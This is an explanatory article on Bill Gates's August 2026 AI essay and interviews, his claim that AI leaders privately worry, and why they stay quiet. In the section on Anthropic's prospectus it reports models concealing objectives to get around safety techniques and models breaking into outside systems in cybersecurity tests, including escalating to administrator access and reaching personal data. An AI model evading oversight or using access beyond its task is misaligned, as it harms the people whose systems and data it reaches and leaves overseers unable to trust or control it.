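# Bill Gates's August 2026 interviews on AI leaders' private fears

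## What did Gates publish in August 2026, and whom did he talk to?

On 26 August 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, published an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) on his personal website, Gates Notes. Its title is "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." He wrote that the world has no plan for AI and that dealing with it should be the world's top priority. He also gave interviews, and in several he added that the people who run AI companies are privately worried but mostly don't say so in public.

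### Gates, Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates was 70 when the essay came out. On its web page, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) writes that he has had only two jobs. The first was at Microsoft. The second, full time since 2008, is giving away the fortune he made there, largely through the Gates Foundation, a charity that works on health, farming and education in poor countries. CNN's *The Whole Story* (2025) put his wealth at about $109 billion, after he had given away some $100 billion. He has since set himself a 20-year deadline to give away nearly all the rest.

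In 2000, a US court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly during years when Gates ran the company. He left his last formal post there, a seat on the board of directors, in 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

By then Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, the company that went on to release ChatGPT, starting with $1 billion in 2019. Gates opposed the investment. Windows Central reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recalled Gates warning that the company would "burn this billion dollars". According to Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, the total had reached $13 billion by the summer of 2023, and Gates himself had been working with OpenAI since 2016. At that time he was still telling people that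 fears of AI destroying humanity were overdone.

Gates told the Times that technology has stunned him three times. The first time was in 1980, with the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons. The second was in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to demonstrate what would soon become ChatGPT. The third was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code.

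### Some terms

ChatGPT is a chat assistant. A user types a question or request in ordinary language, and the software writes a response, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Claude is a rival assistant from Anthropic. Each runs on a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers called parameters. The developer adjusts these by training the program on enormous amounts of text and other data. An *AI lab*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI, is a company that trains its own large models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months.

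Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming. Someone describes what a program should do, and Claude reads the existing files, writes or changes the code, runs it and corrects what fails. That makes it an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

Most frontier models stay on their developers' computers, and customers reach them over the internet. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer then can't recall it or monitor what people do with it. A *token* is a small unit of text or other data, often a short word or part of a longer one, by which companies measure and bill AI use.

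### The essay

Gates argues that the United States' shift from farm work to office work is a poor guide to AI, though people who expect AI to be absorbed like earlier inventions often cite it. In the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed on 31 August as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he says that the earlier shift took several generations and created jobs that called for human thinking, whereas AI can replace the thinking itself. He adds that AI will not stay in one industry, since it can already see, hear, speak and reason and will in time do physical work too. He expects competition to force companies to automate, because when one does so and cuts its prices, its rivals must follow or a start-up will take their place. In his view, the largest change will come once AI does a job with almost no errors, because an employer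 then has no reason to pay a person to supervise it.

Gates sorts the harms into three groups. The first is permanent job losses, starting with entry-level and mid-level work. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, reports that Gates expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be the first desk jobs to go, and robots to compete for construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. The second is deliberate harm. AI lets people with little skill commit fraud, mount cyberattacks or design a new disease, and it gives governments cheaper surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision. Gates also includes harm by AI systems themselves in this group. CNN, in a report that the technology forum Slashdot excerpted as *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, quoted his warning that more powerful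 models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control". The third group covers harm to children and human relationships. Gates worked hard as a boy to learn how to make friends, and he doubts he would have bothered if he'd had an AI companion that never got angry with him. He also worries that pupils who rely on AI will think less critically.

Gates devotes a long stretch of the essay to AI's benefits. He expects faster research on disease, energy and climate. Among his examples of AI already at work is Viz.ai, software that nearly 2,000 American hospitals use to check scans for strokes and other emergencies. In low-income countries he expects the quickest gains in farming, where AI could soon give smallholders better advice on weather, seeds and crop disease than the richest farmers get today. It could also help families with the paperwork for health insurance or food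 aid, and free teachers to spend more time with individual pupils. But he sees the harms arriving alongside the benefits, and would like more time to prepare. He writes that he would probably back a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic pressure to go fast is too strong.

### The three proposals

**New institutions** are Gates's first priority. A labour ministry may understand the job market but not the security risks, and a competition regulator may understand market power but not how a chatbot affects a teenager. He therefore wants each country to create bodies that can set priorities across departments. He also wants a new international organisation that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He writes that AI will require far more than the reorganisation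 of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which served only national security. It will also require some cooperation between the United States and China, he writes, and the institutions will take years to build.

He was more specific in an interview with GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. He said monitoring should be compulsory for any model that can design new molecules, because it might also be able to design a new disease. The rule would cover both free and commercial models, and it would have to stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. The US government's approach was less strict. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but ruled out making this a licence requirement. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates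 said, asking what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

**Human Reserved** is Gates's name for work that machines could do but that society chooses to keep for people. He takes the idea from nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, he would reserve a job if replacing the workers would cause severe economic disruption, or if the work has a human quality that technology should not replace. As an example of the second, he cites the carers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They often knew his father was hungry when he could no longer tell them. Gates also thinks a robot should not tell a patient that a disease is incurable, though nothing technical prevents it.

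Gates gives more detail in the Axios interview *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*. He would reserve some jobs for people permanently, suggesting childcare and jury service, and others temporarily, for workers who cannot realistically start again, such as factory workers late in their careers. Reserving a profession need not keep AI out of it, since teachers and doctors could keep their jobs and use AI to do them better. After discussing shorter working days and earlier retirement with Claude, he estimated that a "very extreme form" of the idea could save 40 per cent of jobs, at least at first. He leaves open who would choose the jobs and by what criteria, how to catch companies that cheat, and what to do about imports from countries that let robots do the same work.

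Gates wants to tax robots and the tokens that AI systems consume. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the price of a robot from taxable profits immediately. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," Gates writes (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The new tax would narrow that gap, slow the replacement of workers somewhat, and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net while income tax receipts are falling. He wants it designed so that it does not hold back purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper health care.

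Gates has argued for part of this since February 2017, when Kevin Delaney reported his first robot-tax proposal in *Bill Gates* (2017). Most people dismissed it then. He concedes that such a tax is economically inefficient but thinks a fast-growing economy can absorb the loss. He also told Axios that it would change the tax system more than anything else has in his lifetime, and that politics is more polarised now than he has ever known it.

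### The interviews

The earliest conversation with a known date was with The New York Times, which spoke to Gates for an hour in the week before the essay appeared. Its photographer took his picture on 21 August at his office in Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle. Ina Fried, the chief technology correspondent of Axios, also met him at his Seattle-area office, but the day and length of their conversation are not public. GeekWire interviewed him on or before the day the essay was published. Pringle, at Fortune, had the essay in advance but reported only on the text.

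Gates posted the essay early on Wednesday 26 August, and Tech Brew, a business newsletter, reported "a flurry of interviews" that same day, including one with the news site Semafor. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* was one of at least three Axios articles based on Fried's meeting with him. GeekWire also published its article that Wednesday. In it, Gates said he wrote the essay because the industry was crossing, one after another, the danger thresholds at which people in AI had said they would stop and think before going further.

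Anderson Cooper recorded an interview with Gates for CNN, and a CNN news report carried by the local station KRDO quoted from it before it aired. The interview aired that evening between 8 and 9 p.m. Eastern time on *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2026). Cooper promised viewers an "exclusive conversation," though at least four other outlets had published their own interviews with Gates that day.

MIT Technology Review and The Wall Street Journal were also among the first to cover the essay. GeekWire lists their headlines on the page for its 29 August podcast. The Review's was "Bill Gates says we've passed AI's danger thresholds. Now what?" The Journal's referred to "three takeaways" from a "5,784-word warning", which sounds like a summary of the essay. Nothing indicates that the Journal interviewed Gates for it.

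The public can check some of these interviews more fully than others. CNN published a rush transcript of Cooper's programme, so readers can follow the broadcast conversation question by question, although it may have been cut from a longer recording. The Times and Axios printed quotations that their reporters chose and set into their own prose. GeekWire did the same, then released audio on the podcast, but only as "highlights". For most of what Gates said that week, readers therefore have his answer but often not the question or the surrounding sentences. Fried discussed her interview on the radio on 31 August, in WBUR's *Bill Gates' big warning on AI* (2026), which gives her account of the meeting rather than a record of it.

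The August round was Gates's first big burst of publicity since June, when he answered a House committee's questions about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At the end of September he made the case again to Ezra Klein, the New York Times columnist and podcast host, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'The most dangerous thing'*. Osmonbekov (2026) covered his warnings for Fortune a day later in *'A billion deaths'*. By then Gates was calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

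## What exactly did Gates say about AI leaders' private fears, and did he exempt Elon Musk?

Gates told at least three outlets, in different words each time, that AI leaders worry in private and mostly keep quiet in public. Of those three, only GeekWire printed a version that mentions Elon Musk.

### The wording in each interview

Gates told GeekWire, "I know they're all worried," and then narrowed this to "all of them that I know, which is basically everybody but Elon." When GeekWire asked whether he was still an optimist, he replied that pessimism doesn't help and that it was "kind of bizarre" to be delivering such a message at 70. But he said in the article's last line that he was very concerned, "and honestly, when you get people one-on-one, so are they."

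Gates told The New York Times, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that "people who understand how good this stuff is" and how much better it is getting are "very worried" in private. The reporter, Karen Weise, wrote in her own words that Gates thinks few tech executives will admit this publicly.

Gates gave the mildest version to Ina Fried of Axios, telling her, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." In a similarly mild summary, Fried wrote that Gates had told her AI companies are more worried than their public rhetoric "can sometimes suggest".

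All these versions describe much the same feeling. They differ more on who has it, and the reporters are more definite about that than the words they quote.

| Article | Who is worried, in Gates's quoted words | Who is worried, in the reporter's words | How worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeekWire | "they", then "all of them that I know" | the people running AI companies | "worried" |
| GeekWire, last line | "people", met "one-on-one" | no description | "very concerned" |
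| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "people who understand how good this stuff is" | tech executives | "very worried" |
| Axios | "anybody" he knows | AI companies | "concerned" |

People who understand how good AI is could be engineers as easily as chief executives. But Gates's claim in the GeekWire quotation to know "basically everybody" does point to leaders, because he could plausibly know nearly everyone who runs a big AI company, but not the many thousands of people who work at AI companies.

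The printed extracts don't show whom Gates meant by "they" in "I know they're all worried." GeekWire printed a longer passage in its podcast notes, which begins with Gates complaining that people in the industry who admit AI's drawbacks are told they are hurting its public relations. An ellipsis separates this complaint from the "worried" sentence, and the missing words may have included the noun that "they" refers to.

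The quotations are also vague about what the leaders fear. Gates's own worries range from job losses to AI systems that nobody can control, and a chief executive could fear one of these and not the others. GeekWire introduced the quotation by reporting that AI companies argue in public over whether the risks are real, while the people running them "already agree" in private. But many people who expect AI to turn out well would also agree that the risks are real.

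Fried wrote that Gates named many of the leaders of the largest tech companies and AI labs, but she didn't print the names. In the Times article, he avoided criticising any company by name. He did complain of attacks on "the person who's the most open about the downsides", and Weise's preceding sentence makes clear that he meant Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. So in the passages these three outlets quoted, Musk is the only AI leader Gates names in his own words, and he names him as an exception.

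Gates spoke more strongly about the silence than about the worry. Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning* repeats his remarks to Semafor that he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy and that he was "deafened by the silence". Tech Brew pointed out that Amodei might object to the first remark. That remark is also hard to reconcile with Gates's own comment to the Times about the most open person in the industry, since by his account at least one AI leader was not keeping quiet.

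### How the claim changed in the retelling

The headline of Jacobs's news story on the technology site TechSpot, *Bill Gates says tech executives are privately terrified of AI*, went furthest beyond Gates's words. The story quoted the Times interview accurately, including "very worried", but "terrified" appears nowhere in the quotations. That word still shaped the response. One reader called the headline "utter BS" because anyone can say that anyone else is privately terrified of anything, and nobody can check. The same objection applies to "worried", the word Gates did use.

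The same reader also argued, more convincingly, that engineers and researchers know the models better than executives do, so if the executives were terrified, those staff should be even more so, and many would stop work and speak out. The reader saw only occasional cases of that. This is stronger evidence against terror than against worry, since people often keep working on things that worry them.

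The headline of the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *IT-компании боятся публично говорить об опасениях из-за ИИ, заявил Гейтс* (2026) translates as "IT companies are afraid to speak publicly about their concerns over AI, Gates said". This shifts the fear from AI itself to talking about it. Gates didn't put it that way, though it is a fair guess at what he thinks, given his remarks about fundraising. A second headline on the same page is closer to his words and describes the industry as "concerned" about the rapid development of AI.

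To Vima, a Greek newspaper, left out the worry. In its retelling of the Times interview, people in the industry "understand privately just how powerful AI has become" but won't say so in public. That is a different claim, and an odd one, because AI companies routinely advertise the power of their models.

Other outlets reported the worry but attributed it to different people. Tech Brew wrote that "tech executives" were "very worried" behind closed doors, but Gates's quoted words were about people who understand the technology. ABC's Good Morning America reported that he alleged executives were "knowingly downplaying" the threats. Weise had used nearly the same phrase about the industry as a whole, but outside quotation marks, so the word "knowingly" may be hers. The word matters because knowingly playing down a danger misleads people, whereas worrying and saying little is discreet. Gates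 did go on to describe executives telling one another not to talk, which comes close to the harsher charge.

Gates did use the word "scared", but about himself and cybersecurity experts, not AI leaders. He told the Times that there was irony in an "innovation lover" like himself being scared. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of his August text, he also writes that the smartest cybersecurity experts he knows are "scared about the next few years" because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix weaknesses. A reader who saw the essay and the interviews on the same day could easily confuse their claims.

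Press reports similarly strengthened Gates's words in January 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Asked how much of a threat superintelligent machines would be, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned". TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity ‘Should Be Concerned’ About This* (2015) described Gates as "frightened", and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reported that he had called AI "scary". Gates was describing his own feelings in writing then, whereas in 2026 he was describing other people's aloud and from memory.

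The Musk remark has been reported more accurately. TNW's *How Bill Gates uses AI* quoted it word for word but didn't explain what it meant. Shortening it to "they're all worried except Elon" drops the words "that I know", which removes the ambiguity.

By 15 September, the American public radio network NPR had also interviewed Gates, in *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (Detrow, Ryan and Jarenwattananon, 2026). The headline describes the executives as worrying in public, less than three weeks after Gates had complained of their silence.

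### Did AI leaders describe frightening scenarios to him?

The idea that AI leaders discuss frightening scenarios in private was in print before Gates's essay. A month earlier, on 24 July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported asking almost every AI leader in private which AI risk worried them most. Almost all of them named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop.

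Axios then described how it might happen. Someone uses a powerful model to find genetic changes that would make a known pathogen spread more easily, escape detection or resist treatment, then makes the candidates with increasingly cheap gene-editing tools. People fall ill before health authorities recognise the threat. Axios called this scenario plausible but unlikely, and did not attribute it to any named leader.

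This is the closest thing to independent support for what Gates said, since Axios put the question to the leaders itself. But anyone who answers "which risk worries you most?" has to name a risk, whether the worry is slight or overwhelming. The answers therefore show that leaders agree on the worst danger, but don't show how much it troubles them. Axios added that the same people say similar things in public, "in more careful ways", so the fear is somewhat less private than the headline's "biggest private fear" implies.

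An earlier attempt had gone less well. In January, Axios' *Bill Gates, other tech leaders reflect on AI fears* (2026) reported that it was hard to get people to open up. Some fell back on safe language, and others talked about their children or grandchildren instead of themselves. Gates deflected with a joke in a live interview at the California Institute of Technology the previous autumn, saying that AI would one day tell him to leave malaria to it and go play pickleball. He said he would be a little disappointed because he isn't that good at pickleball.

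In the quotations from his August interviews with GeekWire, the Times and Axios, Gates does not attribute any scenario to an AI leader. He told the Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be enough to create an engineered disease, but he offered this as his own view. An undated post on the blog KnoxViews quotes him as saying that AI in the hands of people with bad intent creates "lots of scary scenarios". The phrase is close to the one in circulation, but there too he is speaking for himself, and about criminals.

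Gates did give GeekWire one named source for a scenario, a public podcast episode. On 11 August, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as these grow more capable. He also said that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against the people who made them. "These are people who are super expert on the thing," Gates said, adding that they were wondering whether anyone would be able to control it. The episode explains why Gates now takes loss of control seriously, but because it was public and Redwood is not an AI lab, it is not evidence of what chief executives say in private.

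### Two readings of "everybody but Elon"

Gates first said of AI leaders that "they're all worried", then immediately limited the claim to the ones he knows. He added "which is basically everybody but Elon", and the meaning of that phrase depends on what "which" refers to.

Gates's exception for Musk could mean that every leader is worried except Musk. It could also mean that Gates knows every leader except Musk and that everyone he knows is worried, in which case he told GeekWire nothing about whether Musk is worried.

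The word order favours the acquaintance reading, since "which" comes straight after "all of them that I know". Taken strictly, the worry reading also makes Gates contradict himself, because he has just said that all the leaders he knows are worried, and that can't be true if he knows Musk and Musk isn't. But speakers often add an exception this way when they think of it mid-sentence, and most people who hear the remark quickly will probably take it to mean that Musk isn't worried.

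Gates's comment to Axios, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned," is weak evidence for the acquaintance reading. He made no exception for Musk, whom he could naturally have mentioned there if he believed Musk was the one unworried leader. This fits the acquaintance reading because if Gates doesn't count Musk among the people he knows, he had no exception to make. But he was talking to a different reporter, and Fried may have left out what he said next. Her unprinted list of names might settle the matter if Musk is on it.

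Gates's sentence is about who is worried, so he probably did not mean that Musk is the one leader who says openly what the others say in private. The topic of the conversation lends some support to that reading, but Gates would then have had to exempt Amodei too, whom he regards as the most outspoken of all.

### Is Musk unworried?

Musk's record makes the worry reading hard to accept at face value. For years he was the technology industry's best-known worrier about AI. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, reported a conversation between the two men in which Gates said he shared Musk's safety concerns. Gates asked of people who dismissed those concerns, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

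By 2023 Gates and Musk no longer agreed about AI, and Musk was more alarmed. That March, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'* (Mollman, 2023) contrasted Musk's warning with Gates's view that "there's no threat". Later that month Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that he had said the technology "scares the hell" out of him and had warned of outcomes like those in the *Terminator* films.

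In 2023, Gates opposed Musk's call to pause new AI research. He was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands but thought a pause would not keep it from "bad guys" (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). If Gates did mean in 2026 that Musk alone was not worried, the two men had almost exactly swapped positions in three years.

Musk's later statements are more mixed, expressing both worry and optimism. In February 2025 he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he saw a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. But in July 2025, as he launched xAI's model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had more or less reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and that he would like to be alive to see it even if it went badly. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ended a conversation about AI and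 robots by recommending optimism, arguing that an optimist who turns out to be wrong has a better life than a pessimist who turns out to be right.

These remarks leave room for a weaker form of the worry reading. Musk may still think that AI could kill everyone but no longer be troubled by it, as seems to have been the case by 2025. "Worried" can describe either the belief or the feeling. If Gates meant the feeling, "everybody but Elon" would fit a man who had accepted a one-in-five chance of disaster. Reporting the phrase as a claim that Musk thinks AI is safe would still be misleading.

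Running xAI is weak evidence that Musk is calm about AI. He founded the company in 2023, the year he signed the pause letter, and it has competed to build frontier models ever since, so critics could fairly ask how worried he was. But every other lab chief is also building frontier models, and Gates counts them as worried even while complaining that they are "full speed ahead".

### Does Gates know Musk?

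The acquaintance reading also has an obvious problem, because Gates has known Musk for years. They discussed AI in 2015. After Gates published an essay on AI in 2023, Musk wrote that he remembered "the early meetings with Gates" and added, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is" (Fortune, 2023).

So "know" would have to mean something narrower, such as being on good enough terms with a person to hear what they really think. In that sense Gates plausibly doesn't know Musk. In April 2022 Musk refused to discuss philanthropy with him because Gates was still betting that shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, would fall. The insult about AI followed a year later. The quarrel turned bitter in May 2025, when Gates told the Financial Times that the world's richest man was killing the world's poorest children. Musk had led the Trump administration's cuts to government spending, which shut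 down most of the US foreign aid agency.

Gates has stayed on good enough terms with most of the others to dine with them. Mediaite illustrated its article with a photograph of him at President Trump's White House dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Musk did not attend. Guests were unlikely to confide their fears at a dinner with the president, but the guest list suggests whom Gates may have had in mind when he said that he knows basically everybody.

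Another reason to prefer the acquaintance reading is that Gates presents his claim as something he learned from people "one-on-one". If he and Musk no longer have conversations of that kind, Gates would have to judge him by his public statements. Musk has publicly given odds on human extinction, so it would be strange for Gates to single him out as the only AI leader who isn't worried.

Gates most likely meant that he could vouch for nearly all the leaders but not for Musk. If so, anyone who cites him as saying that Musk isn't worried about AI is crediting him with a claim he didn't make. He may have meant that Musk isn't worried, particularly if he was thinking of Musk's mood in 2025 and 2026. In either case, he may have been mocking Musk a little. GeekWire printed no follow-up question that would have clarified what he meant.

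The word "basically" also allows for exceptions. Gates didn't say whether "everybody" includes the heads of Chinese labs, several of which build leading open-weight models, or only the Americans he meets. If he meant only the Americans, his sample leaves out the Chinese lab heads as well as Musk.

Neither GeekWire nor TNW, which both printed the remark, included a reply from Musk or mentioned asking him for one.

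## Why would AI leaders keep their worries to themselves?

Gates mainly blames money. He told GeekWire that people in the industry who admit AI might do harm get the answer "you're hurting our PR while we're trying to raise trillions of dollars." He told The New York Times, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that executives warn one another to avoid the subject for the sake of "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise." In both quotes, Gates was imitating how such people talk. He named no speaker, company or occasion, so he may have been repeating a remark he heard or summarizing a general attitude.

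Gates also told GeekWire that nobody in the industry wants to slow down first. Most people he talks to say that "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too." The attacks on Amodei that Gates complained about give other leaders another reason to say little.

AI leaders' reluctance to slow down also leads them to keep quiet, because a leader who publicly calls the work dangerous then has to explain why they are still doing it.

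### How much money is at stake?

When Gates spoke in late August, the companies behind three leading AI labs had just sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), or were preparing to. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI in February, listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent draft IPO documents to the US regulator. OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, had also filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

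Anthropic's sale was the largest. It had already raised $65 billion from private investors in May. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) reported that its public offering had raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. It also reported that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) adds that SpaceX's total reached $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy extra shares.

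OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. Investors had put more than $180 billion into the company over the years, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). But *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December the company had cut the target for its latest private round from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, and had moved its IPO to the first half of 2027. It had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion by 2 December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

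Anthropic's two rounds and SpaceX's offering raised about $270 billion from investors in 2026, so "trillions" is too high for these two companies. It is closer to the industry's spending on new data centres, which the Times article put in the trillions. Anthropic alone has promised to spend $750 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

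It is less clear that talk of danger puts investors off. In September, Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said that he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about security or operational failures that cost money. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Axios, which quoted him in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), pointed out that investors can do little to hedge against the end of civilisation. Two months later, Anthropic sold its shares above its proposed price range, after warning buyers in writing that AI might threaten humanity.

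This weakens Gates's explanation but doesn't refute it, because executives who believed in August that frank talk would frighten investors had a motive for silence even if they were wrong. Public relations also involves people other than investors. Gizmodo, relaying a CNBC report, wrote that Anthropic planned to list the public's hostility to its products and data centres as a key risk to the business. A lab worried about that hostility has good reason not to add to it by voicing its fears in public.

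### What must a company tell its investors?

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, a document that describes its business and lists the main risks to the investment. The list informs investors, but it also helps protect the company from lawsuits, as Wang (2026) explained for Reuters. An executive who says nothing about danger on stage may therefore have to sign a prospectus that describes it.

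Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, two months after Gates's interviews. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when that company went public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. The models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, and a misbehaving model could undermine that work. Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

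Some of the disclosures are about past incidents. Mills reports that four Anthropic models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

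Even so, critics thought the company had held back. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic covers what AI could cost its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. The law encourages this, because the risk section is for people deciding whether to buy shares. Chakravorti also found a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which is a motive for silence that Gates didn't mention.

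Reports on SpaceX's prospectus describe much more ordinary dangers. According to The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, also focuses on legal and regulatory trouble around Grok, xAI's chatbot. SpaceX was also telling investors that AI offered it a market worth $26.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

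A prospectus is poor evidence of how worried anyone is. Lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, since a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. The company also does not have to state how likely a catastrophe is.

Securities law can also make executives quieter. US rules limit what a company may say to promote its shares while an offering is pending, and lawyers tend to advise caution about everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI both had offerings pending when Gates complained of silence. But securities law can't explain much of that silence, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed both safety and the IPO on a podcast in September.

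### The attacks on Amodei

Anthropic's most powerful opponent is the US government. In February President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. In June, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever", and the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

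That quarrel is an imperfect example of what Gates had in mind. It began when Anthropic refused contract terms that an executive who often warned about AI could still have accepted. But a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. If the ruling is correct, Anthropic suffered partly for what it said. A divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

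Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration blame "doomer" attitudes among tech leaders for AI's bad reputation, according to CTV News. Plain statements can also be badly received. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like this more shocking than the resignation. A chief executive who saw that headline might well say less next time.

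### "If everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too"

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when that remark makes sense. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better for the lab making the choice, taking into account everything it cares about, including its own survival.

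| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a lab scores 4 if both labs slow, 3 if it races while the other slows, and 2 if both race. A lab that slows alone scores 0, because its rival takes the customers and the danger remains. If *p* is the probability that the other lab slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A leader who thinks the other lab is 60 per cent likely to slow will race, even though both labs would do better if both slowed.

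Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would cooperate if it felt sure enough of the other. Private fear doesn't provide that assurance. If both leaders are frightened but each suspects that the other would happily take the lead, both will race. They may race even if each has learned that the other is frightened. If one leader thinks the other doesn't know she is frightened, she will expect the other lab to race in self-defence, and so she has to race as well.

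A public admission can break this chain. When both leaders say publicly that they would prefer to slow down together, their preferences become common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Each then has better reason to put *p* above two-thirds.

The admission might not be enough, because racing remains the sensible choice for each lab if both still expect a race. A lab that secretly means to race also has a reason to lie, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if it can persuade its rival to slow. The admission would work better with something harder to fake, such as outside inspectors in both labs.

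If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the whole market, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from slowing for every possible value of *p*. Racing earns 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Publicly admitting their worries would not stop the labs from racing, since the race didn't result from their misjudging each other.

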